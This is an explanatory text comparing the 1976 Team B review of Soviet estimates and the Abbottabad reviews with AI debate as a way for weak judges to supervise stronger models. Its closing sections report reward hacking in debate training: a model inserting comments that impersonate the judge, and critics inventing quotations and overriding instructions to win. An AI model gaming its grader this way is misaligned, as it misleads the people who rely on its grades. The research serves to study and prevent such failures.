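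A team can do more than a lone critic because its members can divide the files by specialism and write a full alternative estimate. They also disband afterwards, so they worry less about getting on with the analysts they criticise than the staff of a permanent review office do. But whoever picks the members can determine the conclusion in advance, which is the main complaint about the American exercise of 1976.

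### Why the president's advisers wanted a second opinion

Each year the US intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business leaders, retired officers and public figures, thought these estimates were too reassuring.

The board had good reason to complain about the forecasts of the 1960s. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares them with the forces that later appeared. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The forecasts of 1965 and 1966 were also far too low. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led one of the outside teams, writes in his account, *Team B* (1986), that the CIA had recently raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from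 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent.

But the agencies had also overestimated Soviet strength. In December 1957 they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it had only four. Their record was a reason to distrust the forecasts, but it did not show whether the next one would be too high or too low.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes how the exercise began. In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, then head of US intelligence, persuaded the board to first examine an estimate already in progress. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again for a competitive analysis in April 1976. By then George Bush, the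 future president, had replaced Colby, and by June he and the board had agreed on the rules.

Colby had meanwhile ordered an internal review of the CIA's record on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Pipes quotes the board's executive secretary as saying the results were so damning that Bush had no choice but to accept the exercise. Bush approved three outside teams, one for each of those subjects. "Team B" usually refers to the team on strategic objectives, which Pipes led.

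The official side, "Team A", was the group of agency analysts who were already writing that year's estimate before the outside teams existed. They had many more topics to cover and disagreed among themselves. The outsiders could choose which points to attack.

### Choosing people for their conclusion

When the CIA offered Pipes the job, he asked whether his team was to judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. Officials told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. This resembles being assigned a side, except that he was free to agree with the estimate.

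The choice of members made agreement with the agencies unlikely. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says in its introduction that the members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Pipes took two people from a list the CIA gave him and found seven others himself, subject to the CIA's approval. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The Senate committee reported that members of the advisory board also took an active part in selecting the outside teams.

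The members sincerely disagreed with the official estimate, but their dissent lost its usual value as evidence because the organiser had selected them for it. Suppose 20 of 100 experts hold a gloomy view, and an organiser picks ten of those 20 for a panel. A reader who knows this learns from the panel's unanimity only that ten such experts exist. If the organiser had instead picked ten of the 100 at random and eight held the gloomy view, that would be strong evidence that the view was much more common than people had thought.

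The panel's members disagreed more than its critics assumed. Pipes recalls heated arguments over the report's final part, and for a while the members expected to publish separate majority and minority statements. Unfortunately, they eventually edited the text into a consensus. Because the members had been chosen for their pessimism, readers would have learned more from a reassuring minority statement, which the selection couldn't explain, than they did from the consensus.

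### What the team on objectives argued

Pipes and his colleagues had about twelve weeks. They concluded that the agencies' main error was "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. American strategy rested on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. Team B argued that Soviet leaders did not accept this idea, thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were seeking superiority over the United States. It said the Soviet threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

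The team blamed the agencies' reliance on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs of missile silos. Photographs show what a country has built but not why, so an analyst has to assume some purpose to interpret them. An assumption that nobody states goes unchecked. The team wanted analysts to study Soviet military writings and political history as well. That advice is sensible even if the team itself misread those sources.

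Much of the team's physical evidence was not very diagnostic. The team treated the strengthening of Soviet command posts against nuclear blast as clear evidence that the Soviets planned to fight a nuclear war rather than merely deter one. But a government that feared an American first strike would also strengthen its command posts, so that it could retaliate. Because the evidence fits both explanations, an analyst filling in Heuer's matrix properly would have given it little weight.

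The argument about submarines has a more serious flaw. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean, and the official estimate gave the Soviets little chance of learning to do so within ten years. Team B replied that the Soviets were spending so much on new detection methods that the absence of a working system was "difficult to understand", and that they might already have deployed one in secret. If the team's view is supported whether or not a system is found, the search cannot test that view.

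The team also made a better point about the submarines. The agencies had made an unusually firm ten-year forecast despite knowing little about some of the technologies involved. Team B insisted that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero", but that would be true at 1 percent or at 60 percent, and a navy planning its next generation of submarines would respond very differently to the two.

### The meeting and the leaks

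The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November 1976. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the official estimate, let his junior staff open the discussion. Pipes writes that when a member of his team asked the first speaker a question, the young man sat with his mouth open, unable to answer. Pipes thought the CIA had been unwise to send young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to argue against generals and professors. The meeting shows which side argued better that day, which depends partly on age and rank.

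On 2 December the leaders of both teams briefed the advisory board on their findings. Pipes says he listened in disbelief as the official team presented an estimate that now agreed with his own on all the essential points. Bush signed the final version on 21 December.

By then the exercise was no longer secret. The Boston Globe had described it on 20 October, while the teams were still working, and The New York Times reported it on its front page on 26 December. Jimmy Carter, who had promised to pursue an arms-control treaty and cut $5 billion from the defence budget, was about to take office as president. Henry Kissinger, the outgoing secretary of state, called the exercise an attempt to sabotage the treaty. The Senate committee never established who was responsible for the leaks.

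Pipes replies that the board had proposed the exercise long before anyone knew who would win the election. The timing does look accidental, but the findings were deliberately put to political use. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the treaty, and Pipes joined its executive committee in early 1977. In the first weeks of his presidency in 1981, Ronald Reagan gave senior posts to nearly thirty of the committee's members.

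### How much the official estimate changed

People who saw the drafts disagree about the team's influence. Pipes believed the CIA drastically revised its estimate after the November meeting. Stoertz replied, in a letter to the magazine that published Pipes's account, that the estimates had been growing more worrying for several years because the evidence was mounting, and that his analysts had accepted some valid points from the three outside teams without adopting their views.

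The published record mostly supports Stoertz. The 1974 estimate, written two years before the exercise, already raised the question of whether the Soviet Union wanted some form of superiority. The 1976 text went a little further, saying that Soviet leaders hoped their forces would give them more freedom to pursue their aims abroad. According to Garthoff, the exercise made some of the CIA's statements on Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged Air Force intelligence, which already agreed with Team B, but did not lead to significant changes.

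Pipes suggested settling the matter by comparing the draft from before the meeting with the final version. The comparison would show what changed but not why, because new evidence was arriving throughout. An organiser can avoid this problem by having the official team record which argument or evidence prompted each change it makes after the meeting.

### The Senate committee's verdict

In its evaluation, published in February 1978, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of the basic idea. Outside experts knew a great deal about Soviet weapons, and the committee thought earlier estimates would have been better if the agencies had consulted these experts and faced competing assessments. It also found that the outside teams had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions.

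The committee judged the two technical teams most favourably, because they and the official analysts had listened to each other. It was much more critical of the team on objectives. The board and Bush had set up that team so that it reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and the committee thought this had predetermined the outcome. The team was also not closely supervised, and it spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the current one.

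The committee criticized the agencies too, for sending junior specialists to face prestigious opponents and for discussing Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. It said both sides had concentrated on weapons and largely ignored the rest of world politics. It also rejected a press report that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees".

It recommended that the agencies keep commissioning outside critiques, but from broadly representative groups under stricter supervision. It also recommended that future estimates state disagreements openly, give the assumptions and evidence behind each view, and note where they differ from earlier estimates, and that policymakers "define the questions, not the answers".

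Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and pointed out that the agencies already had the right to dissent and often used it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics who disagreed with the official view. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have needed people who had doubted the exaggerated Soviet missile threat of a few years earlier. This is a good argument for matching the critics to the suspected error, but it assumes the sponsor has correctly guessed the direction of the error.

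Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to consider which side was right. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge it from procedure alone. He was right in principle, but in 1978 nobody outside the Soviet government could check most of the answers. Later evidence allows a fairer comparison and casts doubt on the committee's praise for the technical work.

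### What the Soviet forces turned out to be

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defence-industry adviser, to check American estimates of missile accuracy against Soviet records. In 1974 the US agencies thought that the first Soviet missiles whose warheads could each hit a separate target would, at best, land half their warheads within about 470 metres of their targets. After Team B challenged that figure, the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres. The true figure was 650 to 700 metres.

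The difference mattered because a missile silo can survive a near miss. Suppose a warhead must land within 400 metres to destroy a silo, and misses follow a bell curve in every direction. The chance of destroying the silo is then 39 percent with the agencies' first figure, 50 percent with the revised one and 20 percent with a true radius of 700 metres. The original estimate already overstated the threat, and the revision overstated it more. The Senate committee had found the exchange most rewarding on technical subjects, including missile accuracy, yet on accuracy a courteous and well-informed discussion between experts had moved the estimate further from the truth.

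Raymond Garthoff checked other claims and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He was not neutral, since he had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, but many of the claims he checked are easy to verify. The table also includes Podvig's finding on accuracy.

| Subject | Official view | Outside team's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of new missiles | Half of warheads within 470 metres at best | More accurate than that | 650 to 700 metres |
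| Backfire bomber | Mainly for targets near the Soviet Union | Able to reach the United States, with perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 built, with a shorter range than the team thought |
| SS-16 mobile missile | A small programme | A growing programme, with shorter-range SS-20s easily converted to add to it | The Soviets deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
| Finding US submarines | Little chance within ten years | A real chance, and perhaps a secret system already | The feared capability did not appear |
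| Economic limits on strategic forces | Some effect | None, and none likely | Leaders had just slowed the pace of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

The official view was closer to the truth in every row, though it still overestimated missile accuracy and expected at least a few SS-16s. In the two-way count used earlier for judges, these are cases where the challenger tried to overturn an answer that was right or closer to right. Team B was correct that the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low, but it wrongly assumed that the 1976 estimates were too low as well.

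Podvig's figures suggest that the agencies had already gone from underestimating Soviet forces to overestimating them. In 1974 they projected between about 7,000 and 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union planned for 6,200 to 6,500, so even the low projection was too high. The agencies also came to believe that Soviet silos could withstand pressures of at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, when the strongest could withstand 1,500. In 1976 nobody asked a rival team to argue that the threat was smaller, though that would have been more useful.

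Intentions are harder to check. Podvig found that Soviet planners had put most of their effort into ensuring their missiles could survive an attack and retaliate. In the late 1970s they were developing guided warheads, which would have been far better for destroying American silos, but did not deploy them. He found no sign that a first strike was an objective. This is strong evidence against Team B's central claim, although generals may have hoped for more than their weapons programmes could achieve.

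Later events supported one dissent printed in the 1976 estimate. State Department analysts doubted that Soviet leaders expected their position to improve enough over the next ten years to change their behaviour much. Within those ten years, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and called for disarmament. A team of outside experts had developed the Pentagon's view, while the State Department's view appeared only in a short note of dissent.

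### Pipes's defence

Pipes argued that a factual claim is true or false whatever the motives of the person who makes it. Nobody accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of ill will towards the patient. He complained that most of the press speculated about his team's politics without asking whether the Soviet Union was seeking superiority.

This is a fair complaint about anyone who had access to the evidence and ignored it. But the report was secret, so its critics in the press could not check it. Someone who cannot check a claim has to consider how the people making it were chosen, including whether they were recruited for views they already held, and what they were asked to do.

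He also defended his team's interest in old estimates. A single alternative estimate would have done little good if the CIA had then gone back to its old methods. Similarly, after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators examined NASA's management as well as the faulty rocket, because fixing the rocket would not have corrected the habits that led to the disaster. Even Stoertz agreed that later estimates were better, and gave the outside teams some credit for the greater attention to Soviet military doctrine.

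Pipes also distrusted the Senate inquiry. A recently retired CIA officer had drafted its report and, in the first version, accused Team B of reaching its conclusions before seeing the evidence. The committee dropped such accusations from the public version after Pipes, Nitze and Graham objected. His suspicion is understandable, but the finding that Team B's membership was one-sided does not depend on who drafted the report, because the team had said the same about itself.

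A more serious problem is that the team acted as both advocate and judge. Officials had told Pipes to make the strongest case he could, yet the report offered a "responsible, non-partisan evaluation". He later wrote that the evidence proved its main conclusion beyond reasonable doubt. Readers could not tell which passages stated the members' own beliefs and which only argued the assigned case. Israel's review department had the same problem with its paper on Egypt.

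### Which faults come from assigned argument

An assigned advocate gives a one-sided account, which does little harm if readers know this and someone equally able argues the other side. Advocates also tend to become convinced by their own case, as the experiments with debaters showed. Both problems would have arisen in 1976 even if Bush had chosen the team's members at random.

Choosing advocates for their beliefs was a fault of this exercise. Believers will be slow to drop a weak point, and the public will mistake their report for an independent finding. An organiser who still wants believers, because they know the arguments and will work hard, should recruit them on both sides. In 1976 that would have meant one team arguing that the official estimate was too low and another that it was too high, with equal time, access and seniority. Garthoff similarly writes that the country needed a more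 imaginative "Team C".

The exercise also lacked a neutral judge. The advisory board heard both sides in December, but it had asked for the exercise because it already thought the estimates were too low. Bush, who had to sign the result, headed the agency being challenged. Neither could easily have told the public that the challengers had lost. A better judge would have had no part in the original complaint or responsibility for the official estimate, and would have given written reasons for accepting or rejecting each major point.

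No one arranged to score the two sides either. Many of Team B's warnings used words such as "could" and "possibility", so no later event could contradict them. The forecast of perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 is an exception. Each side could have given a probability that the Soviet Union would have more than 400 by that date. It did not, so if Team B had said 70 percent and the official analysts 20 percent, their errors on the Brier score would have been 0.49 and 0.04. One question proves little, but thirty would have given the next administration a good idea of which side to trust.

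The result was politically useful partly because of how the exercise was designed. Any estimate of an enemy's strength will help one side in a budget debate. But with a single rival team, chosen for its pessimism, any new finding was likely to be that the threat was greater than the CIA believed. People who wanted higher defence spending could therefore expect to gain from the exercise and from leaking its result. If a second team had argued the opposite case, nobody could have been sure in advance whom the result would help.

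### The estimates on Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011 US officials used separate reviews for a much narrower question: whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. CIA analysts suspected that he was, but they had no photograph of him and no witness. President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send soldiers, and officials asked analysts who had not worked on the case to look for other explanations.

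According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), the leader of the CIA team was 95 percent sure that bin Laden was there. Most of the senior intelligence officials who reviewed the case said about 80 percent, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60 percent. Published accounts put the lowest figure from the fresh reviewers at about 40 percent. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) gives the full range as 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. Obama found the spread confusing and told his advisers that the odds were really fifty-fifty.

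The four estimates of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent average 69 percent, and only one is below 50, so the disagreement among them does not imply even odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always reduce such a range to a single figure without losing anything that matters to an immediate choice.

A simple average is reasonable here because everyone had read much the same evidence. If two analysts start at 50 percent and each reaches 80 percent after reading the same file, their combined estimate should still be about 80 percent. If they reach 80 percent from independent evidence, each has moved from even odds to 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds gives 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. A decision-maker should therefore ask what evidence each person has seen before combining their estimates.

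It also helps to ask why the figures differ. Morell had lived through the CIA's failure over Iraqi weapons, and he told Obama that the circumstantial case in 2002 had been stronger than the one for Abbottabad. He based his lower figure more on the agency's record with this kind of evidence than on any new fact about the compound. Obama could have asked the team leader whether the 95 percent estimate took that record into account. If it didn't, the leader should have lowered it.

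The next step is to work out how high the probability must be to justify acting. Suppose, with invented values, that capturing or killing bin Laden gains 3 units and raiding the wrong house loses 2. The raid breaks even at 40 percent, so even the most doubtful reviewer has no reason to oppose it, and the argument over the exact figure can stop. If raiding the wrong house loses 6 units, the break-even point rises to 67 percent. The average of 69 percent is only just high enough, so it makes sense to delay and look for evidence that could move the estimate, provided that bin Laden is unlikely to leave in the meantime.

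American forces found and killed bin Laden in the compound that May. The outcome does not prove that 95 percent was the best estimate, since events with a 60 percent chance also happen more often than not. The reviews were still better designed than the 1976 exercise, because the question had a definite answer that officials would soon learn, the fresh reviewers had no known position to defend, and people gave numbers that anyone could compare with the result.

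## Running an AI debate with assigned sides

An AI debate can avoid two weaknesses of the 1976 exercise, which had a single one-sided team and no neutral judge. Each answer gets an advocate, the advocates are equally able because they are copies of the same model, and the judge has nothing to gain from either answer. Researchers can also run hundreds of debates on questions whose answers they already know, and count how often the judge is right.

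### The procedure

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a design that later researchers have adapted. Someone who wanted to run a similar debate would take these steps:

1. Choose a question and two answers. In a test, one answer is correct and the other is the most tempting wrong one.
2. Assign each answer at random to a copy of the same model.
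3. Ask both copies for an opening argument of at most 150 words. They can reason in private first, and neither sees the other's argument until both have finished.
4. Run a fixed number of rounds, such as three, in which each copy reads the transcript so far and responds to its opponent.
5. Check every quotation automatically against the source, and mark the ones that match.
6. Show the transcript to the judge, who picks an answer or gives a probability.
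7. Show the judge the same transcript with the debaters in the opposite order, and average the two verdicts.
8. To train the model, reward the copy whose answer the judge preferred, and repeat with new questions.

Step 7 is needed because language models that act as judges often favour whichever side appears in a particular position. Suppose a judge puts 75 percent on an answer when its defender goes first and 55 percent when the defender goes second. The average, 65 percent, is a fairer measure of the arguments' effect. Human judges would remember the debate the second time, so for them the organiser should randomise the order between debates instead.

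Many experiments leave out step 8. They use existing models and ask only whether the judge decides better after hearing a debate.

### Why refuting a lie should be easier than telling one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models that know more than their supervisors. The method rests on the premise that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

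A lie has to fit with everything else the judge can check. Irving and colleagues played an informal game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was in front of a judge who had not seen it. Each player could reveal one pixel. Suppose the animal is a cat, and the honest player points to its green eye. The liar, who has said it is a dog, can't admit the eye is there, so they call it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green just above or below it. The argument narrows until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player then reveals.

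The same narrowing can settle questions that are far too big for the judge to check. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. At least one of those counts must be false, so the opponent picks a false one and asks the debater to split that half again. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

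Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to compare debate with one-sided advice. A lone adviser succeeds if it can find an argument that the judge accepts. In a two-step debate, the first speaker succeeds only if it can find an argument that the judge would still accept whatever the opponent replied, and longer debates add further replies. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With one-sided advice, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes even on simple steps.

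The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie can fail in several ways. The prime-number debate works because the honest debater knows which half is wrong, but a liar can build an argument so tangled that the opponent can't find the flaw. A judge who already believes the lie may reject the premises of the refutation. Some conclusions, like the Abbottabad estimates, rest on many weak clues, so refuting one proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

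Debate also needs some evidence that nobody can fake. Two people can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer on everyday questions too, such as which restaurant to visit.

### Turn order, rounds and quotations

Whoever speaks second can adapt to what the first speaker said. Irving and colleagues measured this advantage in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge program. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge identified 59 percent of digits correctly from six random pixels, and 89 percent when the debaters chose the six.

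When both programs had to name a digit in advance, the honest one won 90 percent of games moving second and 87 percent moving first. Those figures fell to 82 and 67 percent if the liar did not have to commit. Making both debaters commit to an answer at the start therefore helped the judge more than having the honest program move second.

Khan and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, which removes the second speaker's advantage. But every reply comes a round late, and neither debater can answer a false claim made in the last round.

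In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters, mostly members of a university debate team, wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. The judge saw each pair of speeches only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the judge could have identified them by the delay.

In that experiment the judge decided when to stop and incurred a small penalty for each extra round. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 percent, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds. Requiring at least two rounds, and one more after any change of mind, would have given the honest debater a chance to respond in all of these cases. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate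 whether or not they could ask questions.

Quotation checks matter most when the judge can't see the source. Without them, a debater could invent a story in which the false answer is true. Khan and colleagues used a program that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. A genuine quotation can still mislead if it stops just before an important sentence, but the opponent can then quote that sentence. Debates that aren't about a text need another kind of evidence that the judge can rely on, such as a calculation or experimental data.

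### What a debater gains by winning

Devil's advocates in meetings usually gain nothing by winning, and those who privately agree with the group would be talking it into what they think is a mistake. People in that position probably don't always try their hardest.

Researchers can use a leaderboard to motivate human debaters. Michael and colleagues ranked theirs on one, scoring each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's answer. If the judge finished at 80 percent for one answer, its defender scored −0.32 and the opponent −2.32. Judges had their own leaderboard and scored the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so they did best by reporting what they believed.

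Developers can run an AI model through thousands of debates and reinforce whatever wins, so that even a debater with a weak case learns to look for the best arguments available. But rewarding debaters for persuading the judge is only useful if true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness without retraining any models. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model select the most persuasive one. In debates, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate, because their persuasiveness increased more when they defended the truth than when they defended a falsehood. In consultancy, where one model argues without an opponent, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate.

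This is encouraging, but developers had trained those models to be helpful and honest, which may have made them bad at arguing for false answers. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges questioning GPT-4 as a consultant were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Human consultants fooled the judges 40 percent of the time when they argued for a wrong answer.

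### Gains when the judge could not see the text

The first experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect one. Judges who had not read the full text did no better with the arguments than without them. Later that year, the group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* and still found no improvement.

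Later experiments used longer debates and verified quotations, and judges saw only the parts of the text that the debaters quoted. The questions came from the same collection and were about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No argument | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
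| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It quoted less than half as much evidence as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used. A few months later, Khan and colleagues got better results by using a newer model, choosing prompts carefully and selecting persuasive arguments. In both experiments, judges often made mistakes because the debater with the correct answer had overlooked good evidence, so better debaters might have raised the scores further.

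Human judges' confidence in the later experiment was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Setting aside every verdict in which they were less than 75 percent confident would have left 65 percent of the questions, and they got 94 percent of those right. An organisation that can study doubtful cases further could therefore use debate even if the overall error rate were too high.

Debate can more easily improve accuracy when the text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters have facts that the judge lacks, as the team members did in the murder mystery. A model judge given the whole story was right 92.5 percent of the time, so debate recovered about 60 percent of the accuracy lost by hiding the story. Any honest summary would have produced some of that improvement.

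The adversarial format itself did help, though. Judges in the human consultancies saw more of the story than judges in the human debates (5.8 percent against 3.5 percent) but were still right less often. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant's claims count for little without supporting quotations, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it. In more than half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld key evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

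But the judges in these experiments were about as able as the debaters and lacked only information. People who supervise a model that reasons better than they do may miss its mistakes even if they can read everything it reads. In 2024, Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested judges that were weaker than the debaters but had the same information, and got mixed results.

### Gains when the judge could see everything

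*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem but is less capable than the debaters. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the same experiments with mathematics problems added, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

In these experiments, a stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of further argument, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems, 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and over 700 competition mathematics problems.

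The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which accounts for both mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections, and weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. A perfect judge scores 1. If 61 percent of solutions were correct, a judge who accepted every one would be 61 percent accurate but score only 0.38.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
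| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
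| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate improved on consultancy in five of the eight pairings: both puzzle pairings, the first programming pairing and the first two mathematics pairings. When gpt-oss judged mathematics, it did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, and debate only brought it back to the solution-alone level. The smallest Qwen judge did worse on mathematics after a debate than with no argument.

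A reader of their report objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject solutions about equally often, and that consultancy pushes judges towards accepting. The researchers responded by reporting plain accuracy, which also improved under debate, though by less than the macro-F1 scores suggest. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by about 11 points on both puzzle pairings, 8 on programming with the larger Qwen models, and between 2 and 5 on the two mathematics pairings. On programming, giving the judge a simpler prompt cut the macro-F1 gain from 14 points to 7.

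Every debater was better than its judge at solving the problems, so this advantage can't explain why debate helped only some pairings. In the original five pairings, on programming and puzzles, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Among correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning a debate can test for both conditions beforehand.

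But wherever debate helped in those five pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably often accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny.

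If so, these debates added little to what a stronger model could have done by grading the solutions itself. That is useful when the stronger model is honest, but it offers little protection against a critic that lies, which is the danger debate is supposed to address. These experiments didn't test that danger because the critic was free to give its own assessment.

Argument after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict without the later rounds in 94 to 99 percent of cases. For someone who only wants a solution marked, a single critique takes less computation and works about as well.

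### Training models by debate

Early attempts to train models through debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, with models that debated copies of themselves about texts the judge could not see. The researchers assigned the sides, so each model defended false answers half the time.

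More recent studies test whether debate improves the model's own answers. Developers often train a model by having another model grade its work, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The problem is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to get high grades without doing the task well. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) reports that model judges for mathematics are easy to exploit, and that the solutions that fooled them were ordinary wrong ones, not exotic tricks.

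*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) added a critic to this kind of training. A Gemini model wrote solutions to hard competition mathematics problems as the proposer and argued against them as the critic. A weaker Gemini model, which never changed during training, voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

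Without a critic, the model's grades kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose to 74.7 percent and stayed near there. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3. The two-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than the gain because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

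Without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did so in about 90 percent of its solutions. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic in the debate, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts.

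The critic also learned tricks for winning. At first it often agreed that a solution was right, but by late in training it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The reward for winning had overridden the instruction. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left little room to explain a subtle error.

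When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting it to very short answers, the critic began to invent quotations from the proposer's solution. A quotation check like the one Khan and colleagues used would easily catch this, since the solution is in the transcript. Letting the proposer reply to the critic also helped the weakened judge, but made no difference with the stronger one. A round of rebuttal is therefore worth adding if the judge can't check a critique without help.

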